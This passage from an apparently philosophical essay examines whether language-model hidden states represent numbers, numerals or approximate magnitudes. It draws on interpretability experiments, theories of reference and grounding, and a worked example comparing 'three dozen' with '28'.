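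But the abilities of the whole model don't settle what one direction represents. An adult who can count has exact number concepts, but their ANS estimates are still rough. Barth and Shusterman drew the same distinction between a system and its states in defending Carey. In a language model the distinction applies in reverse, since the system can be exact while one of its states means only "about 92".

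When Claude adds 36 and 59, the rough path in effect selects 95 from the whole numbers ending in 5. This use supports the view that the path represents number, whereas most uses of an infant's estimate would also suit a continuous quantity. It doesn't establish that view, because a continuous quantity can also be used to choose among whole numbers. A shoe shop, for example, measures the length of a customer's foot to choose among whole-numbered sizes.

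The source of the imprecision also differs. In the standard model of the ANS, the same eight dots produce a different estimate each time, whereas a language model computes essentially the same hidden state each time it processes the same prompt. Sampling the next word can add randomness, but Cacioli removed this by always taking the most probable answer. Llama's Weber fraction of 0.20 therefore summarizes errors across many different prompts, not variation between repeats of the same prompt.

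This weakens one reason for giving the model's states approximate contents. On a logarithmic line, 98 and 99 are only 0.010 apart, compared with 0.118 for 8 and 9, but a later layer could distinguish either pair if the positions were stable enough. Compressed spacing alone doesn't make a content approximate, or make it a ratio. Whether the content is approximate depends on how far the position for 98 moves when the surrounding sentence changes. "About 98" is a reasonable description if it often moves past the usual position for 99. But if the positions for the two numbers never overlap, the direction is precise enough for exact contents, even if later layers sometimes don't use that precision.

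### The numeral as a candidate content

There is a serious possibility that a language model represents numerals rather than numbers. A hidden state might represent the number 28, which is even, or the numeral "28", which has two characters. Experiments with dots don't raise this possibility, because the displays contain no numerals.

In Marjieh and colleagues' study, the models' similarity ratings depended partly on the written numerals. When the prompt labeled the numbers as strings, edit distance alone explained 31 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 16 percent when the label was "integer". Numerical distance alone still explained 41 percent with the string label, so the ratings reflected the numbers' values even when the prompt labeled the numerals as text.

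The researchers also had three of the models rate numbers written in base 4 and base 8, which separates a number from its spelling more sharply. In base 8, "77" and "100" share no digits but stand for consecutive numbers, 63 and 64. The table shows how much of the variation each measure explained on its own for two of the models.

| Model and notation | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
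| GPT-4o, base 10 | 43 percent | 36 percent |
| GPT-4o, base 4 | 30 percent | 43 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base 10 | 78 percent | 11 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base 4 | 34 percent | 37 percent |

In base 4, both models' ratings followed the spelling more than the value. The models seem to rely on a numeral's spelling instead when its value is hard to work out. The comparison between bases isn't perfectly fair, because numerals up to 999 have as many as five digits in base 4, which gives edit distance more room to vary. The comparison also covers only the models' answers, and a hidden state could contain a value that had little effect on a rating.

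Other evidence counts against the view that models represent only numerals. Yuchi and colleagues could use probes to decode the size of numbers in different notations. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen apparently chooses a number by its size but writes it with a digit code. A single hidden state can therefore carry information about both the number and the numeral, and researchers have to study each part separately.

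A digit circle might represent the number rather than the numeral. The last digit of 28 is a character on the page, but it is also the remainder when 28 is divided by 10, which is a fact about the number. The base 8 numeral "34" stands for 28, so its position on the circle would be 4 if the circle tracked the last character and 8 if it tracked the remainder. For "twenty-eight", which contains no digits, a position at 8 would also suggest the remainder, or at least a translation into ordinary digits. Lindsey and colleagues' example of the journal *Polymer* suggests that last-digit codes aren't limited to numerals in the prompt, since the prompt didn't need to contain the year 1959.

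The same method works for a magnitude direction. If the direction represents value, "28", "twenty-eight" and the base 8 numeral "34" should all have roughly the same position along it, and changing that position should affect comparisons in the same way for each. If it represents the numeral, the base 8 "34" should be near the ordinary "34". A model might fail this test because it is bad at base 8, so researchers should use only numerals that it converts correctly when asked.

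### Reference through human speakers

Gross and colleagues argue that analog magnitude systems do not represent number, partly because infants and animals have no other speakers to rely on, the way a buyer of gold relies on jewelers and chemists. They did not apply this argument to language models, and its premise may not hold there, because models learn number words from people who already use those words to refer to numbers.

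Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain how this could work using the example of a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved that, so when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke knows nothing true about Peano beyond trivial facts, such as that people call him "Peano", but he can refer to him because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

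Language models also get their words from text with such a history. On this view, if a model wrote "28 is a prime number", the sentence would be about 28, and it would be false. It is hard to explain how people first attached words to numbers, since nobody can point at a number. But a model could use "28" to refer to 28 without any information about how the word got its meaning, just as Luke can refer to Peano without knowing how Peano got his name.

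Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question in deciding whether a model's words refer is whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences from a word, but they think models could learn these, since models are better placed to learn relations between words than anything else. For number words, the inferences would include that 28 comes after 27 and is more than 20.

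Intentions are a harder problem. Luke must in some sense intend to use "Peano" as others do, and a philosopher might deny that a model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Gary Ostertag, who develops this objection, and reply that a child can refer to things without explicit thoughts about language, so any required intention must be undemanding. They leave open whether models have it. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's view that models are not members of our speech community but their words still refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether the text they learn from is intelligible.

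All of this is about the words that models produce. The "28" on a photocopied page also refers to the number 28, but no state inside the copier represents that number. Inferring what a model's hidden states represent from the words it produces requires a theory of what gives internal states their content.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of values inside a language model could be about things in the world, apart from how people interpret them. They call a state referentially grounded if it is about the world in this way. They find that most philosophical theories of representation have requirements close to Shea's. The system has to use information that the state carries, and selection or learning has to give the state a function. Without a function, there would be no difference between getting something right and getting it wrong.

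A hidden state for "28" could meet these conditions. People often wrote "28" because there were 28 of something, interventions suggest that some models use the size of the number a numeral stands for, and training adjusted the models in ways that improved their predictions. One objection is that this training only rewards predicting text, so the state's function might be to predict words rather than to be right about numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case for grounding is strongest for models further trained on people's ratings of their answers. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they also allow that some models achieve grounding in limited domains without such training. Arithmetic seems a good candidate, because the text after "36 + 59 =" is nearly always 95, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to be right about the sum.

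Cacioli's results suggest that the two stages of training contribute different things. Llama spaced numbers just as logarithmically without the later training as with it, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.94. But without the later training, it was right only 50 percent of the time on the comparison task because it couldn't follow the instructions. If content depends partly on use, later training may have given Llama's internal states a new function without changing their spacing.

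*Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises a further objection by questioning what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It is useful here to distinguish grounding from understanding. Nobody thinks that a six-month-old understands the number eight, but philosophers still disagree about whether the infant's estimate refers to it.

A state could also get its meaning from its relations to other states. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this relational grounding and think it isn't enough, because many different networks of relations are coherent and something has to connect one of them to our world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats the relation between referential and relational grounding as the part of their framework that matters most for its own purposes. Numbers may be a special case. If structuralists are right that eight is just a position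 in a sequence, a network with the right relations might represent the eight of arithmetic without any further connection to the world. It would need relations such as sums and products as well as order, since the letters A to I have the same order as the numbers 1 to 9. Representing that a nest contains eight eggs would still require a connection with eggs.

Human usage helps determine what a model's words refer to, but it may not determine what every state the model uses represents. A buyer's word "gold" refers to gold, but this doesn't give the same content to the buyer's visual impression of something yellow and shiny. Similarly, a model's word "28" might refer to 28 while a magnitude direction that the model uses to compare numbers represents something less specific. Human usage is least likely to determine what the model's running total represents when it counts characters. People have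 words for numbers of characters, but the model doesn't get its running total from anyone's use of those words. This running total is the model's closest equivalent of the ANS, and human usage does little to determine its content. Human usage helps most with numerals, which are least like what infants see.

### "Three dozen" against "28"

Suppose a model is asked whether "three dozen" or "28" is the larger quantity, a question much like those Cacioli used, and it wrongly answers "28". If the hidden state for "three dozen" represents something, whether that state is in error depends on what it represents.

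| Candidate content of the state for "three dozen" | What would count as an error |
|---|---|
| Exactly 36 | Any other value, even if the model still picks the right answer |
| About 36 | A value far from 36, such as 20, while 34 would be nearly right |
| A pure magnitude | The wrong ratio to the unit in use, such as 3 to 1 when the unit is a single item |
| Only which quantity is larger | Marking 28 as larger |
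| The expression "three dozen" | Confusing it with another expression, such as "three hundred" |
| The length of the expression | Marking it as shorter than "28" |

If a probe places "three dozen" at about 25, the state is wrong as a representation of 36 or of about 36, but it could still be a good representation of the expression. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to move the state to the usual position for 36. If the model then answers "three dozen", its mistake came from getting the size wrong. A theory on which the state represents only the expression can't easily explain why the correction worked. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have gone wrong at a later stage, or the probe may have found a direction that the model doesn't use.

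Suppose instead that the probe finds a value of 3. This could be a correct count of dozens, just as "one" is a correct count of decks. The mistake would then be comparing 3 dozens with 28 single items as if the units were the same. To compare them in dozens, the model would have to place 28 at about 2.33, which is a pure magnitude or rational number but not a natural number. A model that regularly used such values would therefore be poor evidence that this code represents natural numbers.

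Sasaki and colleagues' account suggests why comparing 28 with three dozen might be hard. They did not test "dozen", but we can treat it as a unit of 12. On a base-10 log scale, the numerals then differ by 0.97 in favor of 28, and the units differ by 1.08 in favor of three dozen. This leaves a margin of only 0.11, well within the range where their models did badly. A model that relied only on which numeral and which unit was larger would choose "28" whenever it gave more weight to the numeral.

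People estimating which of two groups has more dots, one with 36 and one with 28, would also make mistakes. With a Weber fraction (w) of 0.2, they would choose the smaller group about 19 percent of the time. They might not repeat a mistake when shown the same display, but the language model should repeat its mistake when given the same prompt, so researchers can trace where it comes from.

Tracing can't show whether the state represents "exactly 36" or "about 36". If the state is at 34, the model should do well at comparisons with 28 and badly at comparisons with 35. Both interpretations fit these results and differ only on whether 34 was already an error. If the state inherits its content from human speakers, the right interpretation may depend on the sentence. Someone who orders three dozen eggs expects exactly 36, but a reporter who writes that three dozen people came to a meeting may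 not have counted them.
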